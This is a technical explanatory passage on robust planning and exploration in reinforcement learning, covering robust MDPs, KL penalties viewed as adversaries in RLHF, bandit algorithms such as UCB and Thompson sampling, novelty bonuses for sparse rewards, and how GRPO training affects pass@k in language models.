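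Planners must also decide whether a case is a group of users or a single verdict. If the adversary can reweight individual verdicts, a chi-squared set with the same radius gives worst-case scores of 0.46 for policy one and 0.40 for policy two, so policy one again scores higher. When every verdict is a like or a dislike, a policy's worst-case score depends only on its overall share of likes, so reweighting verdicts within a fixed radius lowers every policy's score but never changes their order. The developer has to separate the groups to see that one policy depends more on the mix of users.

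### When choices affect later situations

In a sequence of choices the planner may also be unsure how the environment responds. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which each situation is called a state. An action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to the next state s′ with a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The value v(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy expects from there on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

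v(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′).

It breaks a long plan into single steps, because the value of the next state summarises everything that follows it.

Transition probabilities usually come from limited data. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the form of robust Markov decision process on which much later work builds, though Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. Each pair of state and action has its own set of possible transition probabilities, and the Bellman equation acquires a minimum:

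v(s) = the maximum over a of the minimum, over all P in the set for (s, a), of r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′) × v(s′).

In a simple example, an assistant's user is either present or gone for good. Each day the assistant gives either an ambitious reply, which earns a reward of 1, or a plain one, which earns 0.8. The developer estimates that users return the next day with probability 0.90 after an ambitious reply and 0.92 after a plain one. Few users have seen ambitious replies, so the first probability could be as low as 0.75, while the second is at least 0.90. A user who has gone brings no further reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

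A policy that earns r each day and keeps the user with probability q has value v = r + 0.9qv, so v = r/(1 − 0.9q). With the estimated probabilities, ambitious replies have a value of 1/0.19 = 5.26 and plain ones 0.8/0.172 = 4.65. In the worst case, the values are 1/0.325 = 3.08 and 0.8/0.19 = 4.21, so the robust policy gives plain replies. An error of 0.15 in one probability lowers the value of ambitious replies by 42%, because the added risk of losing the user recurs every day.

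A computer can find the robust values by starting with a guess and applying the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. If we start from v = 0, the first pass gives 1 and the second gives 1.675, both with ambitious replies. A robust planner looking only two days ahead would therefore still choose the higher immediate reward. On the third pass, ambitious replies score 1 + 0.675 × 1.675 = 2.13 and plain ones score 0.8 + 0.81 × 1.675 = 2.16, so the planner switches to plain replies. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge on 4.21.

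### Rectangularity

This method assumes rectangularity, which means the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state independently of those for every other state. The version above makes a stronger assumption, that the adversary can also choose separately for each action. The name refers to the shape of the set of allowed probabilities, which is a box with one side for each state.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because the worst choices, found one state at a time, always combine into a single environment in the set. Without it, they may not be compatible, and the Bellman equation then describes an adversary more powerful than the real uncertainty. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case can then be NP-hard even for a fixed policy, so no fast method is known for all such problems. In the proof, only one state gives a reward, and the adversary must choose an environment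 in which the learner visits all states equally often in the long run. To keep the learner away from the rewarding state as long as possible, the adversary would need a route that passes through every other state exactly once before returning, and deciding whether such a route exists is a classic hard problem.

If the adversary must fix the probabilities for all of a state's actions together, a policy can guarantee more by randomising. Grand-Clément gives a two-state example in which one action leads to a payoff with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where the adversary can choose any p from 0 to 1. A policy that always takes the same action is guaranteed nothing, because the adversary can set that action's probability of a payoff to zero. Taking the first action with probability 0.73 guarantees 0.85.

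Rectangularity has a drawback when one unknown affects several states. Suppose between 30% and 70% of an assistant's users are experts. Its first reply is terse, which works for experts, and its second is detailed, which works for everyone else. If θ is the share of experts, the expected number of successful replies is θ + (1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is. A rectangular set lets the adversary use θ = 0.3 for the first reply and θ = 0.7 for the second, even though no population has both shares, which gives the plan a worst case of only 0.6. The planner would then prefer a plan that guarantees only 0.7.

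Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, likewise describe rectangular sets as tractable but conservative. Intermediate models link some states and leave others independent. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies such sets, for planners who believe only some states share a common cause of uncertainty.

RLHF mostly avoids the difficulty because the unknown is the reward, while the next state is certain when a language model adds a token to its answer. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy reaches that state and takes that action. As Grand-Clément explains, this makes robust planning over rewards tractable without rectangularity, for instance as a linear program when there is a finite list of candidate reward functions.

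One of Grand-Clément's examples also shows a limit of robust planning. Of two actions, one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but it is not known which is which. The best robust policy chooses between them at random at every step, and with γ = 0.9 its expected total reward is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A policy that can observe its rewards tries one action, uses the result to identify the better one, and has an expected total of 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. But if the set of possible reward functions also contains every one in between, the adversary can make both actions give 0.5, so there is nothing to learn and the guarantee falls back to 5. A worst-case planner can therefore assign zero value to an experiment that would be very informative in most of the environments in its set.

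### A penalty on the policy as a form of robustness

RLHF normally maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), with no explicit adversary. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to maximising the worst-case expected reward when an adversary can alter the reward within limits.

Write Δ(y) for the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, with a negative Δ(y) meaning an increase. The adversary may choose any alterations for which

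the sum, over all responses y, of π₀(y) × exp(Δ(y)/β) is at most 1.

Reductions make this sum larger and increases make it smaller, so the adversary must offset every reduction with an increase elsewhere. It can lower the policy's expected reward by at most β × KL(π ‖ π₀), because the average of Δ(y)/β − ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] under π is at most zero. This is an average of logarithms, so it is no greater than the logarithm of the average, which here is at most the logarithm of the sum above, and so at most zero. The adversary achieves the full reduction by setting Δ(y) = β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], which lowers the reward of every response that training has made more likely.

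In the earlier example with a long and a short response and β = 0.5, the best policy gives the long response 88% of the time. Against this policy, the adversary lowers the long response's reward from 1 to 0.717 and raises the short one's from 0 to 0.717, so changing the policy's probabilities would not increase its expected reward. The policy's penalised score is also 0.717.

The policy's true expected reward is therefore guaranteed to be at least its penalised score, provided the true reward differs from the estimated one only by alterations within the limit. A larger β allows larger alterations but lowers the score. In the example, the guaranteed minimum is 0.93 with β = 0.1, 0.72 with β = 0.5 and 0.56 with β = 2.

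In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) had proved a related result for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices over many actions. The bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. The constant does not affect which policy is best, but it does affect the robustness guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues show that when the bonus is analysed directly, the adversary can only raise rewards, and the original reward is not among those it can choose. The KL version gives the same trained policy, but its adversary can also lower rewards, so it is worth guarding against.

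The theory is weaker for changes in the environment. Eysenbach and Levine prove that entropy-regularised training maximises a lower bound on the worst case if the reward is replaced by its logarithm plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. That term is hard to compute without a good model of the environment. In their simulations, a robot trained with an entropy bonus learned several routes for inserting a peg into a hole, while a robot trained without one learned a single route. When they moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, the first robot still succeeded and the second failed. Both failed when the hole was moved further. In another task, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus withstood strong disturbances.

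A KL penalty does not make RLHF safe against all errors in the reward model. Suppose the model overrates one response that the reference policy sometimes gives and is right about all the others. The sum in the limit then exceeds 1, so this error is outside the set for every β. A weaker guarantee still holds, equal to the penalised score minus β × ln(the sum), and how much weaker it is depends on β. If the reference policy gives a response one time in a thousand and the reward model overrates it by 5, the guarantee falls by 1.57 when β is 0.5 and by 0.02 when β is 2.

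Like the penalty, the set does not depend on how much feedback people have given. The largest reduction it allows for a single response is β × ln(1/π₀(y)), which depends only on β and the response's probability under the reference policy. With β = 0.5, this is 0.35 for a response with probability 0.5 and 3.45 for one with probability 0.001. Allowing larger reductions for rarer responses is sensible if the reward model is least reliable on them, which is plausible when the judged responses came from the reference policy.

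*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves more generally that for any collection of reward functions, entropy-regularised training on some single reward produces the robust policy. This result is even less useful for choosing a penalty, because the reward in the proof is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, and the developer would have to solve the robust problem first to compute it.

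## Why must a learner explore, and how much does exploration cost?

The robust methods described so far find the safest policy given a fixed set of evidence. A developer whose chatbot serves thousands of users can also gather more evidence, because users judge every reply. Each reply pleases or annoys the current user, and it also changes what the developer knows when the next user arrives.

The bandit problem isolates this tension. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. Each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. The problem leaves out the harder task of exploring through long sequences of linked choices.

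Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, measures a learner's performance by its cumulative regret,

R(T) = μ\*T − the sum, over rounds 1 to T, of μ(option chosen),

where μ is an option's true average reward and μ\* is the highest of these averages. This is Savage's notion of regret added up over many rounds. It uses true averages instead of the verdicts that happened to come in, so a lucky like doesn't reduce it.

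Suppose the true shares of users who like reply styles A, B and C are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, all within the developer's 95% intervals. C is the best style, so using B instead loses an average of 0.1 likes per user, and using A loses 0.2. Regret is the sum of these losses over T users. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss per user stays the same. If it grows more slowly, the average shrinks towards zero.

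### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner always picks the option with the best average so far. After the first 100 verdicts that is B, at 0.67. Nobody sees A or C any more, so their averages stay at 0.60, and the developer returns to them only if B's average falls to 0.60. B's true share is 0.70, so such a fall becomes less likely as verdicts accumulate, and the chance that it never happens is about 64%. In that case every later user sees B, which loses 1,000 likes over 10,000 users. The developer's estimate of B becomes very accurate, but the estimate of C is wrong, and only showing C to more people could correct it.

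Repeating the robust choice is worse. A's interval already has the highest lower end, which rises towards 0.60 as more users see A, while the lower ends for B and C stay at 0.43 and 0.17. A developer who keeps choosing this way will probably show A for ever and lose 0.2 likes per user.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with a larger gap. Two options give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and otherwise give 0. A greedy learner tries each once. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good option gives 0 and the bad one gives 1. The bad option's average then stays above 0, so the learner never returns to the good one. It loses an average of 0.8 per round, so expected regret over T rounds is at least about 0.008T.

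A greedy learner can avoid getting stuck on an inferior option if it knows enough about how the rewards are related. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove this for problems with a finite list of possible reward patterns. Greedy choice succeeds, meaning that regret grows more slowly than T, exactly when knowing an inferior option's true average would be enough to reveal that it is inferior. If the developer knew that the best style pleases 80% of users, an average settling at 0.70 would show that B is not the best. Without such knowledge, everything the greedy developer sees is consistent with B being the best style, and there is some chance, possibly very small, of staying with B for ever.

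Jedor and colleagues show that greedy choice can also beat more careful methods in practical settings with many options and little time. If dozens of options are nearly as good as the best, discarding one after an unlucky start hardly matters, and a careful method may still be sampling them all when time runs out. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration imposes a risk on the current user mainly for the benefit of later ones, and greedy choice avoids that risk.

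### Exploring on a schedule

The simplest remedy is explore-first:

1. Try each option N times.
2. Compare the averages.
3. Use the option with the best average in every remaining round.

The choice of N trades reward lost during exploration against reward lost afterwards by settling on the wrong option. Trying a poor option N times loses up to about N in reward. An average of N verdicts has an error of about 1/√N, so if the learner picks the wrong option, it is probably within about 1/√N of the best, since a larger gap would have shown up in the averages. The learner therefore loses at most about T/√N over the remaining rounds.

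With T = 1,000,000 users and N = 1,000, the two losses are about 1,000 and 32,000. With N = 100,000, they are about 100,000 and 3,200. They are equal at N = 10,000, where each is 10,000, or T^(2/3). Slivkins's exact bound includes another factor that depends on K and the logarithm of T, but it still grows mainly as T^(2/3).

Epsilon-greedy spreads exploration over time. In each round the learner picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average so far. In the chatbot example a random pick loses 0.1 likes on average, so with ε = 0.1 exploration alone loses 0.01 likes per user. That comes to 100 likes over 10,000 users and 10,000 likes over a million. A constant ε prevents permanent lock-in, but regret grows in proportion to T because the learner keeps testing A long after the evidence shows that A is worse.

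Reducing ε over time fixes this. If ε is about t^(−1/3) in round t, it falls to 10% by the thousandth user and 1% by the millionth. The number of exploratory rounds and the regret then both grow like T^(2/3), and the learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

Reducing ε faster can work much better. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, report that setting ε to K/(d²t) makes regret grow only with the logarithm of T, provided d is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. The gap between C and B is 0.1. With d = 0.09, ε is 370/t, so choices are purely random only for the first 370 users. A cautious developer who doesn't know the gap might set d = 0.01, which gives 30,000/t and makes the first 30,000 replies random. The gain may be small in practice, since *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*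 (2014) cites an earlier experimental study that found no practical advantage in reducing ε.

Both methods fix the amount of exploration without looking at the results, and they test a poor option as often as a promising one. Slivkins notes that if the learner fixes its exploration phase in advance and ignores later results, its worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). To achieve slower growth, the learner must adapt its exploration to the results it sees.

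### Upper confidence bounds

One way to adapt is to score each option by the upper end of an interval around its average. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace this idea to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. The best-known version, UCB1, dates from 2002. The learner tries every option once, and then in each round t picks the option with the highest index

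average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as n grows and rises very slowly with t, so the learner never gives up on an option permanently.

After the chatbot's first 100 verdicts, 2 ln t is 9.21, and the indices are as follows.

| Style | Average | Shown | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
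| B | 0.67 | 15 | 0.78 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 5 | 1.36 | 1.96 |

The next user therefore sees C. If C's average stayed near 0.60, its index would fall below B's after about eight more users, and the next user would see B. A would not be shown until much later, because after 80 verdicts its true average is unlikely to be much higher than its observed one.

A share of users can't exceed 1, so indices of 1.45 and 1.96 are too high. The bonus comes from an inequality that holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. A refinement called KL-UCB sets the index at the highest share that is still compatible with the data, judged by its KL divergence from the observed average. A simple version gives indices of 0.75, 0.93 and 0.98, and C again has the highest.

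Choosing by the upper end is an example of optimism. Slivkins explains that an option can have a high index because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to pick it. If the option is good, the learner gains reward; otherwise, the new verdicts shrink the bonus and the index falls.

The same reasoning gives a bound on the regret. Suppose every observed average lies within its bonus of the true average, which is very likely. The best option's index is then at least its true average, μ\*, so any option the learner picks must also have an index of at least μ\*. But an option's index exceeds its true average by at most twice its bonus. The learner can therefore pick an option whose true average is Δ below the best only while Δ is at most 2√(2 ln T / n), which means while n is at most 8 ln T/Δ². Each of those picks adds Δ to the regret, so the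 option adds at most about 8 ln T/Δ in total.

For the chatbot, this gives 8 × (1/0.2 + 1/0.1) × ln T = 120 ln T, plus a small constant. With 10,000 users, the guarantee limits the expected loss to about 1,100 likes, which is no better than showing B to everyone. With a million users, the limit is about 1,660, while showing B to everyone would lose 100,000. Ren and Zhang report that later work tightened the guarantee, reducing the leading constant from 8 to 2 for the same bonus and to just above 1/2 for a smaller one.

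### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the oldest method on this list in a 1933 paper on clinical trials. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each option's true average, draws one number at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw.

The learner starts by treating every share of likes between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the distribution Beta(1,1). Each like adds 1 to the first number and each dislike adds 1 to the second. After 48 likes and 32 dislikes, A has Beta(49,33). B has Beta(11,6) and C has Beta(4,3). The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a + b), so the means are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.57. The standard deviations vary more, at 0.05, 0.11 and 0.17.

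The draws might be 0.58 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.74 for C. The developer would then show C. If the user liked it, C's distribution would become Beta(5,3), with a mean of 0.63. If not, it would become Beta(4,4), with a mean of 0.50. The developer would draw three new numbers for the next user.

Over many draws from the current distributions, B is highest about 49% of the time, C 31% and A 20%. These are also the probabilities that each style is best, given the evidence and the starting assumption. C has the lowest mean but gets almost a third of the trials because its wide distribution often produces high draws. If C received bad verdicts, its distribution would narrow around a low value and high draws would become rare.

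UCB1 always makes the same choice from the same evidence, so a developer who waits a day for verdicts would show C to everyone that day. Thompson sampling would spread those users over all three styles. It also lets the developer use prior knowledge by starting from a distribution other than Beta(1,1). A good theory of its regret came late. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi say the first proof that its regret grows logarithmically came in 2012.

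### How fast regret grows

The growth rates matter most when T is large.

| Regret grows like | Methods | Increase when T goes from 10,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| T | Greedy; epsilon-greedy with constant ε | 100 times |
| T^(2/3) | Explore-first; epsilon-greedy with ε near t^(−1/3) | 22 times |
| √T, apart from a logarithmic factor | UCB1, for the least favourable gaps | 10 times |
| ln T | UCB1 and Thompson sampling, for fixed gaps | 1.5 times |

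UCB1 appears twice because the reward lost to exploration depends on whether the gaps between options stay fixed as T grows. Telling apart two options with a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials, and each trial of the worse one loses Δ in expected reward, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. The logarithm appears because wrongly neglecting an option loses more reward over a longer future, so the learner has to be surer before it does so.

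A tiny gap is hard to detect, but ignoring it adds little regret. Over T rounds, a gap of Δ adds at most ΔT. Regret is largest for gaps near 1/√T, which are just too small to detect in time, and both calculations then give a regret of about √T. Slivkins proves that no method can achieve worst-case regret below order √(KT).

These guarantees concern the average over many runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi warn that UCB's regret can still be of order T in an unlucky run, and that the probability of such a run falls only as an inverse power of T. Logarithmic expected regret therefore does not guarantee low regret for a developer who runs the process once and cares about the bad cases.

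The guarantees also assume that users' tastes stay fixed. An adversary who knows that the learner follows a deterministic rule such as UCB1 can make every choice the learner makes fail while letting some other option succeed at least half the time, so regret is at least T/2. Randomising choices defends against this. Exp3 picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(−η × its estimated total loss), where η controls how sharply the probabilities respond to losses. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form when the reference policy gives every option equal probability. Because the learner sees only the chosen option's result each round, it estimates that option's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing it.

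Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that Exp3's regret is at most √(2TK ln K) against any sequence of rewards fixed beforehand. For three styles and 10,000 users, this bound is 257, which is lower than UCB1's original guarantee. For much longer runs with stable tastes, UCB1's guarantee is lower because it grows logarithmically.

### The least exploration a good method needs

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best possible for fixed gaps. Their bound applies to any method whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem of the given kind. This condition is needed because a developer who always shows C without looking at the evidence has no regret when C happens to be best. In the long run, a method that meets the condition must try each inferior option at least about

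ln T / KL(inferior option, best option)

times. The divergence here is between the two options' reward distributions, and it measures how quickly verdicts distinguish them.

A's true share is 0.60 and C's is 0.80, so the divergence for A is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105. For B it is 0.028. With 10,000 users, ln T is 9.21, so the formula gives about 88 trials of A and 327 of B. The regret is then 88 × 0.2 + 327 × 0.1, or about 50 likes. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit.

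The proof compares the real problem with a slightly altered one, in which B's true share is just above 0.80, making it the best style. Bad luck could still give B an average of 0.70 after n trials, with probability roughly exp(−0.028n). After 327 trials, that probability is one in 10,000. If the learner would abandon B after such a result, at most 10,000 remaining users would miss out on B's advantage, so the expected loss is about one user's share of that advantage. After half as many trials, the probability is one in 100 and the expected loss covers about 100 users, which is √T. If the learner kept stopping at that halfway point as T grew, its regret on the altered problem would grow like √T, which the condition forbids. The learner has to keep testing B because it can't tell which of the two problems it faces.

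UCB1's regret has the same logarithmic form as this bound, but with a larger constant. KL-UCB comes arbitrarily close to the bound for yes-or-no rewards. Ren and Zhang report that Thompson sampling attains it for many standard families of distributions.

### Earning while learning, or finding the best by a deadline

Cumulative regret counts every poor choice the learner makes, which isn't always the right measure. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, giving a patient the worse treatment does harm. A cosmetics company testing face creams finishes testing before it sells anything, and it cares mainly about how good the chosen cream is.

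The second situation is called pure exploration. After n trials the learner recommends one option, and the learner's simple regret is how much worse that option is than the best one. Every trial uses the same amount of resources, whichever options it involves.

Methods with low cumulative regret do worse here when n is large, because they rarely try options that look inferior. Bubeck and colleagues prove, for three or more options with yes-or-no rewards, that a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret forces a larger lower bound on simple regret. If C gets a run of bad verdicts early on, UCB1 will return to it only about ln n times. The chance that a sample misleads the learner falls exponentially with the sample's size, so with a sample of size ln n it falls only like exp(−c ln n), which is n^(−c), for some constant c.

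If the learner instead gives every option the same number of trials, the sample for each option grows in proportion to n, and the expected simple regret falls exponentially in n. For the three styles, the bound Bubeck and colleagues prove for equal allocation is 0.04 after 300 trials, 0.0007 after 1,500 and 0.000005 after 3,000. Doubling the number of trials roughly squares the chance of a mistake under equal allocation, but divides it by a fixed factor under UCB1.

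The advantage of equal allocation may appear only in long campaigns. Bubeck and colleagues show in theory and in simulations that UCB can recommend better options after a small or moderate number of trials, because equal allocation uses many trials on obviously poor options. A developer can also give UCB a larger uncertainty bonus, which weakens its guarantee on cumulative regret but improves its guarantee on simple regret.

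A paid labelling campaign for RLHF resembles pure exploration. Raters receive the same fee whether a response is good or bad, no customer has to rely on the bad ones, and the developer cares about the final policy. Bubeck and colleagues recommend simple regret for cases like this, where trials use up a budget but don't bring in rewards. A live chatbot that learns from its users' likes is closer to the medical trial, because a user receives each response it tries. A labelling campaign differs from pure exploration in that it has to teach a reward model about many prompts instead of finding one best reply style. The developer can't divide the labels equally among all possible responses, so it also has to decide which ones are worth paying people to compare.

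## Why is exploration harder when success is rare or comes late?

In a bandit problem, every trial gives the learner some evidence about the option it tried. In many other tasks, the learner gets no reward until it has made a long series of correct choices. For example, a corridor might have 20 doorways, each with a left and a right door. At each doorway, one door leads onward and the other leads back to the start. The learner gets a reward of 1 for getting through all 20 doorways, and no other reward.

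A learner that chooses at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of success on each attempt. Every failed attempt earns 0, whether it ended at the first doorway or the twentieth, so the learner can't use these rewards to improve its policy. Treating each complete route as an option in a bandit doesn't help, because UCB1 begins by trying every option once and there are over a million routes.

Epsilon-greedy can do far worse than random choice. Suppose a learner must choose the right-hand door at 20 doorways in a row, but has learned to go left because the left doors pay a tiny reward. With ε = 0.1, it goes right only 5% of the time, so the chance of going right 20 times in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. The learner has to keep exploring in the same direction to reach the end, but after each random step to the right, it usually goes left at the next doorway.

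A methodical learner needs at most 21 attempts. It remembers which doors have led onwards, goes to the first doorway it hasn't solved, and tries a door there. Each time it fails, it learns which door is correct at that doorway, so after at most 20 failures it knows the whole route. This works only because the learner can see how far it has got. If every door led onwards and only the last room showed whether the route was right, each failure would rule out just one of about a million routes, and no strategy would be much faster than guessing.

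### Bonuses for unfamiliar situations

A learner can make progress before its first success if it gets a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has visited the situation. After 1,000 random attempts at the corridor, the learner has got through the first doorway about 500 times and through the first nine about twice. The bonus is then about 0.04 for the room behind the first doorway and 0.7 for the room behind the ninth. UCB uses a similar bonus for single options, but here the bonuses add up over a sequence of steps, so a large one nine doorways ahead can change which door the learner chooses first.

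Counting fails when situations rarely repeat exactly. A video game screen may differ from every earlier one by a few pixels, so almost every count is 0 or 1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts, which come from a statistical model of the screens seen so far. A new screen gets a higher pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. One of their tests was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, with rewards hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that random play finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Learners without special exploration methods averaged about 2,500 points. With pseudo-counts the average was 3,700, and the learner explored 15 rooms.

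Burda and colleagues proposed a simpler measure of novelty, random network distillation. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the learner has reached. Its error is small for familiar kinds of screen and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. With this bonus, the learner averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21 without any reward from the game.

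The choice of what the network predicts matters because prediction errors come from noise as well as ignorance. A learner that gets a bonus for failing to predict the next screen could stay forever in front of a television showing static. In the test version of Montezuma's Revenge, which sometimes repeats the player's last move at random, a learner with this bonus kept stepping back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict which one it would be in. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than a learner with no bonus. In random network distillation, the right prediction depends only on the current screen, so random moves do not keep the error high.

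A delayed reward also counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts 5% as much as an immediate one, and with 0.999 it counts 74% as much. When Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 for the game's own rewards, scores rose considerably, but the learner still only occasionally finished the first level. That level has six doors and four keys, and each key works once. The player must save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving some nearer doors shut even though opening them earns points immediately. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

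### Returning before exploring

Learners that follow bonuses can also fail to use what they discover. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes two ways this happens. In "detachment", the learner forgets how to reach a promising place it once visited. In "derailment", it fails to get back there before it starts exploring again. For example, suppose a learner knows the first 15 doors of the corridor but acts at random 10% of the time. It picks each door correctly 95% of the time, so only 46% of its attempts get through all 15.

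*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that avoids both problems. It keeps an archive of "cells", which are groups of similar game states, together with a route to each. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it without any random actions.
3. Explore from there at random, and add new cells and better routes to the archive.

This is close to what the methodical learner does in the corridor. In a second phase, the method turns the best routes into a policy that copes with small disturbances. *First return, then explore* reports scores above human performance on every Atari game that earlier algorithms had failed to master, and improvements of orders of magnitude on Montezuma's Revenge. Returning to an earlier state is easy in a simulator that can restore it, but can be much harder for a physical robot.

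### Checkable answers and pretrained models

A similar problem arises when developers train language models on mathematics and programming tasks. A program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, so random choice would practically never produce a correct solution. Training can succeed because it starts from a base model, which has already learned to write plausible solutions from existing text. Similarly, a learner in the corridor that starts out picking the right door 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts instead of one in a million.

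The base model also limits which solutions training can find. Suppose the learner picks the right door 90% of the time at 19 of 20 doorways, but only once in 1,000 tries at the other. It gets through all 20 about once in 7,400 attempts, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the base model's prior knowledge a "double-edged sword" for this reason. Text that departs from that knowledge is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training makes unusual attempts even less likely.

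Novelty bonuses are hard to adapt to text. Yang and colleagues describe methods that give a language model a bonus for improbable tokens and point out that the model can raise this bonus by writing incoherently. Other methods measure novelty over a whole solution, but it is still unclear whether they reliably detect a new line of reasoning.

### How success reduces variety

A widely used RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This score sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from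 that problem.

Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) explain in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* why this favours the most common correct solution. Suppose a group of 16 contains six correct answers that use a familiar method, one that uses a rare method, and nine wrong answers. Each correct answer gets a credit of +1.13, so the familiar method gets 6.8 in total and the rare one gets 1.13. The familiar method becomes more likely relative to the rare one, so it appears even more often in later groups. A method that the model uses in 1% of its answers is missing from 85% of groups of 16 and gets no credit from those groups.

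Researchers usually track this loss of variety with the policy's entropy, which is minus the sum of π(y) × ln π(y) over all responses. With two possible responses, entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. In entropy collapse, entropy falls towards zero during training. Once a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the rewards within a group hardly differ, so GRPO has little to learn from.

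### One attempt or many

Two measures show what a model gains and loses in this process. Pass@1 is the average share of problems a model solves with a single sampled answer. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves one of two problems in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

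Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and also tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
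| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, without adding new ones. On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, one trained model solved 19, and the base model solved all of those and four more. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success. In a set of school-level questions, the researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test.

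The loss of entropy explains only part of the difference. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although in theory the penalty should help, because the best policy under it keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, known as distillation, raised the success rate at every k they tested.

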